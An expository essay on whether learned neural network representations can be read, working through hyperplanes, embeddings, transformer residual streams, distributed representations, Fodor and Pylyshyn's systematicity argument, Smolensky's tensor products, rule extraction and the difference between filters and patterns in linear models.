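# Can Learned Representations Be Uninterpretable by Nature? What Weighted Sums, Hyperplanes and Embeddings Allow Us to Read

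## Weighted sums, hyperplanes and embeddings, and four ways they could be unreadable

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the steps and their order, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside them to reduce the network's errors on examples. The values that a trained network computes between input and output are its internal representations. Nobody writes these values by hand or labels them, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what they represent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty of this work to the fact that people decide how such a system learns but not what it learns.

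Some writers hold that learned representations cannot be read, even in principle, because of the mathematics that networks use. A network computes with weighted sums, divides its inputs with flat boundaries, and stores what it learns as points in continuous spaces. Other writers think this makes the representations hard to read but not impossible. The dispute is difficult to judge without understanding the mathematics, which is fairly elementary, and without specifying which of at least four meanings of "cannot be read" is intended.

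### One weighted sum and its hyperplane

A weighted sum multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds the products, usually along with a constant. This is written w·x + b, where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the constant. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. An artificial neuron, or unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation.

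MIT's 2025 lecture notes on machine learning work through an example with two inputs, the weights −1 and 1.5, and the constant 3. For the input (3, 2), the sum is −3 + 3 + 3 = 3. For (4, −1), it is −4 − 1.5 + 3 = −2.5. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum puts the first point in one class and the second in the other. The inputs for which the sum is zero form a straight line between the two classes, passing through (3, 0) and (6, 2). With three inputs, they would form a plane. For any number of inputs, the boundary is called a hyperplane.

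The weight vector is always perpendicular to its hyperplane. In the example, the step from (3, 0) to (6, 2) is 3 to the right and 2 up. Applying the weights to that step gives −1 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 0, which means the weight vector and the step are perpendicular. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give the general argument. If p and q both lie on the hyperplane, then w·p + b and w·q + b are both zero, and subtracting one from the other leaves w·(p − q) = 0.

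The step of 3 right and 2 up leaves the sum unchanged from any starting point, so (7, 1) gives −2.5 just as (4, −1) does. Someone reading a unit can therefore work out from its sum how far an input lies from the hyperplane, and on which side, but not where it lies along the hyperplane. If the unit has a thousand inputs, the input can move in 999 independent directions without changing the sum.

Different weights can also describe the same line. Doubling both weights and the constant leaves the line unchanged, and the Georgia Tech slides point out that the formula uses three numbers for a line that needs only two. Where the boundary runs therefore depends on the ratios between weights, not their absolute size, though even the ratios are easy to misread as a ranking of which inputs matter.

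Learning machines of this kind go back to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958), which describes a hypothetical nervous system in which light-sensitive points send impulses to association units over largely random connections. Each association unit fires when its excitatory impulses minus its inhibitory ones reach a threshold. Learning changes how strongly these units act on the responses, until different kinds of pattern tend to set off different responses. Rosenblatt reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer confirmed the main predictions.

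Some theorists of memory thought that the brain stores coded images, so that anyone who knew the code could reconstruct what an organism remembers. Rosenblatt denied that any such simple mapping exists. In his machine, a memory is a preference for one response over another, spread over so many units that removing some of them weakens every association slightly without erasing any. He was denying that the original stimulus could be recovered this way, which is a much narrower claim than that nothing in the machine has a meaning.

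### Layers, embeddings and bases

A layer is a set of units that all take the same inputs. If we stack their weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, the layer computes σ(Wx + b), where σ is the nonlinear function and b now holds one constant per unit. A common choice for σ replaces every negative number with zero. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

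The earlier example extends to a layer of two units. The first has weights −1 and 1.5 and constant 3, as before, and the second has weights 1 and −1 and constant 1 (another of MIT's examples). The input (4, −1) gives the sums −2.5 and 6, so the activations are (0, 6). The input (7, 1) gives −2.5 and 7, so the activations are (0, 7). Only the second unit's value distinguishes the two inputs.

The pair of activations is a point in a new two-dimensional space. This point is an embedding, a vector that stands for a word, an image or some other item inside a model. A teaching page from Dartmouth describes the hidden layer of a small classifier as a learned embedding, which training arranges so that a flat boundary can separate the classes. That boundary is curved in the original input space. The same page shows that the next layer's matrix can also be read exactly by columns. Each activation scales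 one column, and the output is the sum of the scaled columns. A unit therefore has one set of weights for what it detects and a different set for what it contributes to the next layer.

Writing down an embedding requires a basis, which is a set of axes. In a layer of units, the obvious choice is one axis for each unit, but infinitely many other choices describe the same points. For example, if a point is (3, 4) and the next unit has weights 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 10. If we rotate the axes so that the first one passes through the point, the point becomes (5, 0) and the weights become (2, −1). Both of the point's coordinates have changed, but the weighted sum is still 10.

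A nonlinear function that acts on one coordinate at a time removes this freedom. For example, setting negative coordinates to zero gives different results in different axes. So the units' own axes are special where the units apply such a function, but no axes are special where vectors only pass through weighted sums. Looking at units one by one is therefore less arbitrary in some parts of a network than in others, though this does not show that single units have meanings.

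### Discriminative models, generative models and transformers

A discriminative model separates classes. Given a photograph, it returns "cat" or "dog", or a probability for each. One of the Dartmouth networks is a small example. The best output it could learn for any point is the probability that the point belongs to the positive class. Training rewards whatever helps to tell the classes apart, so if the shape of the ears is enough, the model doesn't need to represent the tail.

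A generative model produces data, such as new photographs or text. It has to capture at least roughly how the parts of an example fit together, so for a picture of a cat it needs the ears, the tail, the fur and a plausible background. This is usually a larger task than classification. A related criticism in Georgia Tech's slides is that classifiers that start from assumptions about how the data arose solve a harder problem on the way to an easier one. Intuitions differ on whether a model that has to represent more is also easier to read.

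A transformer is a network design for sequences, most often text. It looks up a learned embedding for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. One part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it scores how relevant other positions are, turns the scores into proportions, and adds up transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions. This is also a weighted sum, but its weights change with every text, while an ordinary unit's weights stay fixed after training. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network of the kind described above that transforms each position separately.

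Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its result to it, and this running vector is the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the vector at a given position after L layers is

h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L),

where h_0 is the token's embedding and every other term is what one part of one layer added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. That is still far fewer than the number of units that write to it, a squeeze that invites superposition, the storing of more features (properties of the input) than there are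 dimensions.

Researchers disagree about how much the addition helps a reader. Elhage and colleagues call the structure of the stream deeply linear and take it as a reason to think that transformers can be broken down into separate contributions. An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects that the sum holds for only one text at a time. If a vector v is added at layer 10, the stream at layer 20 does not simply shift by v, because the layers in between respond nonlinearly to the change. The note adds that even a network without a residual stream is linear in this weak sense, with a weight of one on its latest layer and zero on all the others. The objection seems right about predicting the effect of a change, but the breakdown into contributions is still exact for a given text, a convenience that many other designs do not offer.

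The earlier point about bases implies that the axes of the residual stream should be arbitrary, since layers read from it and write to it through weighted sums. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and found that the axes are not entirely arbitrary. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes mean nothing. Yet the performance of a version with simplified normalisation barely changed when they rotated all its matrices to match a new set of axes. Models trained with random rotations built in did as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from their residual streams. The researchers suspect that the cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its adjustments one coordinate at a time, but they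 do not claim to have proved it. These results suggest that the axes partly reflect how the model was trained, but that the model does not need this to perform well.

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are both transformers and generative models. To produce text, the model computes one weighted sum of the final stream vector for each token in its vocabulary, turns the results into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Computing these probabilities is the same operation that a classifier performs, with tens of thousands of classes instead of two. "Discriminative" and "generative" describe what a model does, while "transformer" describes how its parts fit together, so an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

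### Four meanings of "uninterpretable by nature"

A representation might be unreadable because its reading is *not unique*, meaning that several incompatible interpretations fit equally well. In a line drawing of a wire cube, for example, either of two faces can be the front one, and nothing in the drawing settles which. Different interpretations do not make a representation unreadable if each converts exactly into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit or coordinates on rotated axes. Barez and colleagues discuss a harder case, a direction in the residual stream (a fixed weighted combination of its coordinates) that can push a language model towards or away from refusing a request. They warn that finding one such direction does not show that it is the only or the complete structure that carries refusal. But several partial accounts may all be true together. Non-uniqueness becomes a barrier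 only when the accounts contradict each other and nothing about the model decides between them.

In other cases a reading may exist but take *too much computation* to find. Even very simple models can raise problems this hard. According to MIT's notes, finding the single hyperplane with the fewest errors on a training set is NP-hard, which probably means that the worst cases take time exponential in the number of examples. That result is about finding a classifier, not reading one, so it does not show that explanation is out of reach. Nor do the demands of present methods that Barez and colleagues list, such as computing power, researchers' time and slow experiments, because these can be reduced. Showing that a representation is unreadable in this second sense requires a proof about the task of reading itself.

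An explanation can also be easy to obtain but too long for a person to follow. Each line of a telephone directory is clear, but nobody can hold the whole directory in mind, and any summary leaves out most of the numbers. The simplest transformer, which Elhage and colleagues consider in the 2021 paper, poses a similar problem. It has no layers and goes straight from a token's embedding to a prediction of the next token. It amounts to a table of how strongly each token predicts each possible next one; "Barack", for example, predicts "Obama". Every entry makes sense, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries. Shorter accounts of the table exist, but the question is whether any of them is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model does.

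Finally, a model's categories might have *no human counterpart*. A dog presumably sorts smells into kinds that its owner has no concept of, and it may do so consistently. Barez and colleagues allow for this when they define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. But they define a feature more narrowly, as a representation that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. Under that definition, a search for features could never find one without a human counterpart, so it is better to leave open whether every feature has a human name. Lacking a word for a category is also a smaller obstacle than lacking the concept, because people can coin words. A category that someone could learn from examples would be unfamiliar but still readable.

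These meanings are independent and need different remedies. A faster computer would help with the shredded letters but not with the wire cube. A new vocabulary might help the dog's owner, but it would not shorten the telephone directory.

All four differ from *not yet interpreted*, which describes the state of research at some date. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for well over a thousand years because evidence about the script was lacking, not because of anything in the script itself. Likewise, failed attempts to read a network do not by themselves show that any of the four barriers exists. Barez and colleagues describe the main problems of their field, which are incomplete explanations, poor scaling to large models and unreliable control, as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They work on these problems themselves, and they support their judgement by pointing to active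 research, not to a proof that the research will succeed. Anyone who concludes that the problems are fundamental also needs an argument, and has to specify which of the four barriers they mean.

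## 1986 to 1995: distributed representations and the argument that they have no readable parts

Rosenblatt's machine spread each memory over many units. In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists developed connectionism, a theory of the mind based on the same idea. Critics replied that such a code has no parts that could function like words in a sentence. Both sides were arguing about human thought, but people later used the critics' argument to claim that if the code has no parts, nobody can work out why a network gave the answer it did.

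### Patterns instead of single units

The simplest way to store items in a network is to give each item its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items.

Suppose a network has to record where a dot lies on a page. Each unit could respond to its own tiny square. Alternatively, each unit could respond to a dot anywhere inside a large circle, with the circles overlapping. One active unit then narrows down the dot's position very little, but the dot must lie where the circles of all the active units overlap, and that region is small. Hinton and his co-authors measure accuracy by how many different patterns appear as the dot moves a standard distance. They show that it is proportional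 to

n · r^(k−1),

where n is the number of units, r is the radius of the circles and k is the number of dimensions (two for a dot on a page). Doubling the radius doubles the accuracy for the dot. For a feature with six dimensions, it multiplies the accuracy by 32. Vaguer units therefore make a more precise code, as long as only a few features are present at once.

Each unit in such a network indicates only vaguely where the dot is. But anyone who knows where the circles are can locate the dot from the whole pattern of activity, so the code is readable at that level.

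The chapter also describes a small network that learned to connect 20 three-letter words with 20 randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. It produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit slightly raised the error rate for several words rather than deleting a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of some other word.

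Hinton and colleagues write in the chapter that it would be wrong to treat distributed representations as an alternative to semantic networks, which are diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links. They present distributed representations as one way of implementing such schemes, but add that the higher-level description may capture only the coarse features of what the network does. On this view a network has readable structure, though an account of that structure may be only approximate. Readers have taken the chapter to imply more than this. *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a set of course notes by Bau (2024), attributes to the three the view that the cooperation between units is "essentially irreducible".

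### What the family-tree network learned

The researchers chose the meanings in the word experiment, but Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, determined the patterns by training and then inspected the result. His data were two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, yield 104 facts about these people. The network received a person and a relationship and had to activate the output units for everyone who fits. For example, given Colin and has-aunt, it had to activate the units for both of Colin's aunts.

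Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were alike. The 24 person units fed into a group of only six units, and all information about the first person had to pass through those six. The relationship had its own group of six. Two further layers combined the two groups and led to the 24 output units.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, until it answered all of them correctly. He then tested it on the other four. One run got all four right, and a second run from different random weights got three. Simple correlations between people in the input and people in the output could not have produced these results, because the correct answer in each test had never appeared with the input person during training.

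He then plotted the weights from the 24 people to the six units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not code nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar patterns. Unit 2 coded generation, with an intermediate activity level for the middle generation. Unit 6 coded the branch of the family. The facts given to the network did not explicitly mention generations or branches.

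None of the six person units coded the person's sex, though most people would expect it to matter in a family tree. Hinton's explanation is that every relationship on his list already fixes the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is a woman regardless of whose aunt she is. One of the six relationship units did code the sex of the answer. Someone who looked for a unit coding sex among the person units would have found none and might have concluded that the code was opaque.

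Hinton used weight decay to make the network's weights easier to interpret. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2%, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. He also noted the drawback that two units can end up sharing one job, each with weights half the size. This happens because weight decay pushes down the sum of squared weights, and the squares of two halves add up to less than the square of the whole.

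This is one tiny network, and Hinton describes only three of its six person units in detail, but it refutes the claim that a learned distributed representation can never have readable parts. Hinton also suggests that instead of claiming a unit means "old", one can list the people for whom it is active. This avoids the question of whether the network understands what old means. Such a list is practical for 24 people, but it would be far too long for all the sentences a language model might receive, so someone would have to find a shorter description that fits.

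Hinton drew an analogy with science, where researchers often need to find the right terms before they can state a law. But he added that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made of a very large number of statistical laws that needed heavy computation to yield a prediction, which is close to the telephone-directory problem.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on constituents

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known attack on connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They start from a property of thought they call systematicity, which means that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think others related to it in content. For example, anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog.

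A system that works on symbols, which they call Classical, explains this easily. Its expression for the first thought has three constituents: a symbol for the dog, a symbol for the cat and a symbol for chasing. The same symbols in another order make the second thought, so a system that can build one expression has the parts to build the other. If a thought is only a pattern of activity, nothing guarantees that the patterns for the two thoughts have anything in common. A designer could build a network that had one thought but not the other, and the theory would not explain why human minds are never like that.

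Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where its states represent things, though they allow that a network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, but if it does so by implementing a symbol system, it is not an alternative to symbols.

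Connectionists already knew of the difficulty behind this. Hinton and colleagues had described a network that codes a dot's horizontal position in one group of units and its vertical position in another. With two dots, two units are active in each group, and nothing records which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. They call this the binding problem. A network with one unit each for dog, cat and chase would have the same problem, since "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" would switch on the same three units. The remedy they outlined was to combine each part with its role to make a new pattern, and to represent the whole as the sum of these patterns.

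Neither half of the dilemma makes networks unreadable, and Fodor and Pylyshyn do not claim that it does. They insist that connectionists are committed to representation, and that any connectionist model must specify what the network's states represent. In one of their examples, a network for a wire cube that can be seen in two ways, every unit is labelled with a visual feature. If a network turned out to implement a system of symbols, that would count against connectionism as a rival theory of mind, but it would help anyone trying to read the network, because there would be constituents to find.

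### Saba's argument that composition cannot be undone

Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, turned the old dispute into an argument against explanation in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, published in Communications of the ACM. He starts from a 2020 paper by Browne and Swift, who argued that a network cannot be explained without semantics, an account of what its internal values mean. They concluded that researchers must either extract the semantics of the hidden layers or "concede defeat", and Saba chooses the second option.

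His argument has three premises: explanation requires semantics, semantics requires invertible composition (one can always recover a compound's components from the compound), and composition in deep networks is irreversible. It follows that nobody can explain a deep network. He credits the first premise to Browne and Swift and the other two to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Saba's case for the third premise rests on an example. In it, someone explains that a network labelled a picture "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and that with 0.87 the label would have been "car". Saba replies that this explains nothing, because even with only two inputs, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights have a weighted sum of 0.87. He adds that once the network has combined several values into one, the individual values are lost, and he calls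 their recovery undecidable.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to someone who has seen nothing but the output, 0.87. In a trained network, the weights are fixed. Suppose this neuron's are 0.5 and 0.3, with no constant. Infinitely many input pairs still give 0.87, including (1.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 2.4), because every point on a line parallel to the neuron's hyperplane gives the same sum. But when the network processes a particular picture, the neuron receives only one pair, which anyone running the network can record. If the pair is (1.2, 0.9), the first input contributed 0.60 and the second 0.27. The same is true at every layer back to the pixels. Explaining a run means following these values forwards, so nobody has to work out the inputs from the output.

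Irreversibility also does not distinguish networks from symbolic programs. A pocket calculator that shows 12 might have added 7 and 5 or multiplied 3 by 4. We can't tell which from the result, but that doesn't make calculators inexplicable. Saba says that symbolic systems are different because they keep the syntactic structure, a map of how the components were put together. But that map is a record kept alongside the result, and a full list of a network's activations and weights is also a record, although a much less convenient one.

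"Undecidable" is also the wrong word. In the theory of computation, a problem is undecidable if no procedure can answer every instance of it correctly. Splitting 0.87 into two numbers is easy, but there are too many answers. This problem is non-uniqueness, the first of the four barriers.

The record of a run does not refute Saba's first premise. It shows that an input contributed 0.60 but not what that input represents, and a complete trace of a large network could contain billions of such contributions. Someone still has to find out what the values represent. Saba grants that a group of hidden units together usually represents some recognisable feature, such as a cat's whiskers, which means the group has some semantics.

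Some people really are in the position he describes. An applicant turned down by a bank's model, for example, may see only the score. A later layer of the same network is in a similar position, because it receives a vector but has no access to the steps that produced it. A vector alone has no unique decomposition. For example, (2, 4) could be the sum of (2, 1) and (0, 3), or of (1, 1) and (1, 3), or of any other pair with the right total. The objection therefore reduces to the question of what else is known besides the vector, and one answer is almost as old as the 1988 argument.

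### Smolensky's tensor products

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a way of storing structure in vectors, which he called tensor product representation. Fillers are the elements of a structure, such as dog and cat, and roles are the positions they occupy, such as subject and object. Each filler and each role has its own vector. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector and arranging the products in a grid, with one row for each number in the filler's vector. This grid is the tensor product of the two vectors. Adding the grids for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole structure.

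Take two roles, subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), and two fillers, dog = (2, 1) and cat = (0, 3). Writing each grid row by row:

- dog as subject: [[2, 2], [1, 1]]
- cat as object: [[0, 0], [3, −3]]
- the sum: [[2, 2], [4, −2]]

Multiplying each row of the sum by the subject role, entry by entry, and adding the products recovers the subject. The first row gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the second gives 4 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 2. Each role multiplied by itself gives 1 + 1 = 2, so we divide by 2 to get (2, 1), which is dog. The same steps with the object role give (0, 6), then (0, 3), which is cat. Both fillers are recovered exactly, although neither appears as a row or column of the sum.

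The sum also preserves which animal is the subject and which is the object. If the cat is the subject and the dog the object, the sum changes to [[2, −2], [4, 2]]. Adding the two fillers without their roles would give (2, 4) in both cases.

This recovery, called unbinding, requires the roles to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If subject and object were both (1, 1), the grid would be [[2, 2], [4, 4]], and only the total (2, 4) could be recovered. The roles need not be perpendicular. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to use, for each role, a vector that gives 1 when multiplied by that role and 0 when multiplied by any other. Such vectors always exist if the roles are independent. For the roles (1, 0) and (1, 1), they are (1, −1) and (0, 1).

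The other condition is that the reader knows the roles. Someone who assumed that they were (1, 0) and (0, 1) would split the grid [[2, 2], [4, −2]] into its columns, (2, 4) and (2, −2). Bound to the assumed roles, these fillers add up to the same grid as exactly as the original fillers and roles do. So the decomposition is unique only once the roles are fixed. A list of known parts can similarly help to fix the decomposition, as can the assumption that only a few parts are present at a time, which underlies the sparse dictionaries of the 2020s.

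Tensor products disprove the general claim that vectors cannot be combined reversibly, but whether they answered Fodor and Pylyshyn was disputed. Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the constituents are not present in the combined vector in the way words are present in a sentence, so they cannot cause anything. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several offered in reply to the challenge, and finds it generally unclear whether these models met it. *Systematicity*, a comparison of human subjects with simulations, found that two widely used kinds of network generalised less from structure than people did, while tensor networks overcame this limitation. But the tensor networks had the structure built in, so the work left open whether ordinary training would produce anything similar.

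### Filler-role structure in current networks

Two papers from August 2026 looked for tensor products in networks not designed to contain them. Smolensky co-wrote the longer one, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the fillers and roles in an input. It then fits vectors for them, and one fixed linear transformation, so that the resulting formula matches the network's own vectors as closely as possible. Finally, the researchers replace the network's vector with the formula's and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

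They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They trained ten copies of each of four designs, including a multilayer perceptron and a transformer, on each task. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the substitution gave the correct output more than 99% of the time on average in eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3% in the other. When all letters had the same role, so that the formula recorded which letters were present but not their order, the substitution did poorly. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours makes the formula more flexible, with 729 roles instead of the 21 for positions, but the substitution did worse in every case. So having more numbers to adjust does not by itself explain the success.

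McCoy and colleagues then tested seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. They trained a separate decoder to take the vector that each model computes at the full stop after a list or a sentence and reconstruct the preceding words. Then they gave the decoder the formula's vector instead. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder reconstructed the words perfectly from either vector. For lists of nouns, it did about as well with the formula's vectors as with the real ones.

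For more complex sentences, roles based on word position worked substantially better than roles based on grammar. The formula therefore captured mostly word order at the full stop, rather than syntactic trees. The decoder also made fewer mistakes, often far fewer, with the formula's vectors than with the model's own. McCoy and his co-authors infer that the models realise the structure imperfectly and that the formula is a cleaned-up version of it. They may well be right, but a formula that is more accurate than the model is not completely faithful to it, and the two differ where the model's vectors are noisy.

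A separate decoder can show that information is present in a vector without showing that the model uses it. To test use, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-20b tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar, and replaced its vectors for the varying part of the input at every layer. They report that tensor products approximate these representations well. When they edited the representations so that "clever" described the object instead of the subject, the model treated "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula correctly predicted the vectors for sentences in which it was. This last result is the closest to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, because it suggests that the networks combine words and positions in a regular way rather than storing each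 pair separately.

Zhang and McCoy used sentences of one fixed form, "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. In six small recurrent networks trained on number sequences, replacing the network's vector with the one given by the formula yielded 99.97% accuracy on average. For three models built to produce sentence embeddings, the formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors. For three language models it accounted for over 60%, which could leave more than a third of the variation unexplained. They suggest the language models' figure is lower because nothing in their training requires the vector at a full stop to summarise its sentence.

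Zhang and McCoy used activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and observes the output. In their prompt, an actor will see the student, and OLMo-2-13B has to complete "the student will be seen by the". Copying the right activation from a run about a linguist makes "linguist" a more likely answer. Instead of copying, Zhang and McCoy used their formula to compute the difference between the actor and linguist vectors. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of 0.9998 across all layers and positions, and the results for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20b were just as close. The formula supplies only the difference between two fillers, and the rest of the vector still comes from the model, so the result is strong evidence about how the subject is stored but weak evidence about everything else in the vector.

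These results bear on Saba's third premise because they show that, in these models and on these inputs, researchers can take apart a composed vector, change one part and predict the effect. But the researchers chose inputs whose structure they already understood and supplied the roles themselves. McCoy and colleagues point out that a good fit does not prove that the network contains only the structure in the formula, because a richer scheme of roles can imitate a poorer one. They also do not claim to explain how the network produces its vectors. The worked example had more than one solution when the roles were unknown, as they are for a text whose relevant parts nobody can list in advance.

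### Rules extracted from trained networks

In the 1990s other researchers took a more practical approach to the same problem and tried to translate trained networks into the if-then rules that symbolic programs use. For a single unit whose inputs are either on or off, the principle is simply to find every set of inputs that is enough to make the unit fire and write each one down as a rule.

The number of rules grows quickly. If a unit has 20 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and fires when the total reaches 10, then any ten active inputs are enough, and the complete list has 184,756 rules. The unit can also be described exactly in one line by saying that it fires if at least 10 of the 20 inputs are on. Whether it has a short explanation therefore depends on the language the explanation is allowed to use.

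In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik built a method, MofN, around rules of this form. It sorts a unit's weights into groups of similar size, replaces each weight with its group's average, drops the groups that make no difference, and writes what is left as "if at least M of these N conditions hold". One of their tests used networks that recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins. The input was 57 DNA letters with four input units each, 228 in all. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks, and people could read them.

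These networks were unusually easy to read because their hidden units started out with names. Towell and Shavlik had built the networks from rules written by biologists and then trained them further on examples. In a network trained from random weights, a rule that refers to hidden unit 17 explains little until someone finds out what unit 17 responds to. The method also treats units as either on or off, so it would have trouble with Hinton's generation unit, whose intermediate level is meaningful. And it needs weights that fall into a few groups, because a unit whose weights all differ may have no short rule.

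Size makes each of these problems worse. A unit that takes input from a residual stream with 1,280 coordinates, as in the 200-million-parameter model described earlier, would have 2^1,280 input combinations, a number with 386 digits, even if every coordinate were only on or off. Exhaustive extraction, which was exact for small units, is therefore infeasible for networks of this size. A cleverer search would not have to check every combination, and the hardness proofs of the 2020s address how far such a search can get.

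In the mid-1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik avoided the hidden units altogether. Their program, Trepan, gave the network inputs, including made-up ones, recorded the network's outputs, and fitted a decision tree to the results. The amount of computation no longer depended on counting combinations inside the network, so the method could work with any classifier. But the tree only approximated the network's behaviour, and it did not show what the hidden units represented.

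## Up to 2014: what the weights of a single linear classifier say

Towell, Craven and Shavlik translated their networks into rules and trees because nobody could read the hidden units directly. A single linear classifier has no hidden units and gives each input exactly one weight, so many people have thought it needs no translation. They read the size of a weight as how much the input matters, and its sign as the direction of the effect.

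Neuroscientists relied on this view when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. A classifier might learn to tell from a scan whether a volunteer is imagining a movement of the left hand or the right. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and each cube supplies one input, so researchers could draw the weights on a picture of the brain by colouring the cubes with large weights. Gotsopoulos (2018) describes drawing the weights as a typical approach for linear classifiers. Researchers called these pictures importance maps, relevance maps or sensitivity maps, although they had no agreed rule for making them. A reader who sees a coloured region on an "importance map" will naturally assume that it has something to do with the imagined movement.

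### Large weights on irrelevant inputs

That assumption can be wrong even when the classifier is the best one possible. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, which the journal NeuroImage printed in February 2014. Their simplest example has two electrodes. The first picks up the brain signal of interest, s, mixed with a distracting signal such as the heartbeat, d. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

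x1 = s + d
x2 = d

Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves exactly s, so the best weights are (1, −1). Because the two weights are equally large, a map of them would colour both electrodes' locations, even though the second electrode contains no information about s.

An input that is useless on its own can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first input and identical averages on the second. The first input has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has almost none (0.04 in their sample). But the noise in the two inputs is correlated, so the second input helps cancel noise in the first. The best classifier gives the first input a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

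Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to what the model predicts, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in other inputs. Conversely, an input that contains plenty of signal can have a weight of zero or the wrong sign. Haufe and his co-authors imagine a surgeon who consults a weight map before removing brain tissue. Even with a classifier that works correctly, the surgeon could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

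### Filters and patterns

The weight vector is a recipe for extracting the signal from the inputs, and Haufe and colleagues call it a filter. A brain map is supposed to show how strongly the signal appears in each input, and with which sign. They call the vector that contains this information the activation pattern, or pattern for short. For a model with one output, it is

pattern = (covariance matrix of the inputs × weights) / variance of the output.

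Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together and zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

Suppose that s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1. The first input contains both, so its variance is 2. The second contains only d, so its variance is 1. Their covariance is also 1, because d is all that they share. The covariance matrix is therefore [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives:

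- first input: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- second input: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The output is s, which has a variance of 1, so the division changes nothing. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first electrode and not in the second.

The multiplication works because it gives the covariance of each input with the model's output. Here the output is s, which covaries with x1 and is independent of x2.

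Both vectors are correct. The filter (1, −1) describes how this classifier detects the signal, and the pattern (1, 0) describes what the signal looks like in the data. The brain maps were misleading because researchers drew filters and read them as patterns. The two are only guaranteed to point the same way if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of neighbouring parts of a brain.

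Geometrically, the output changes fastest in the direction of the weight vector, but when the signal changes, the data move along the pattern. In the electrode example, these directions are 45 degrees apart.

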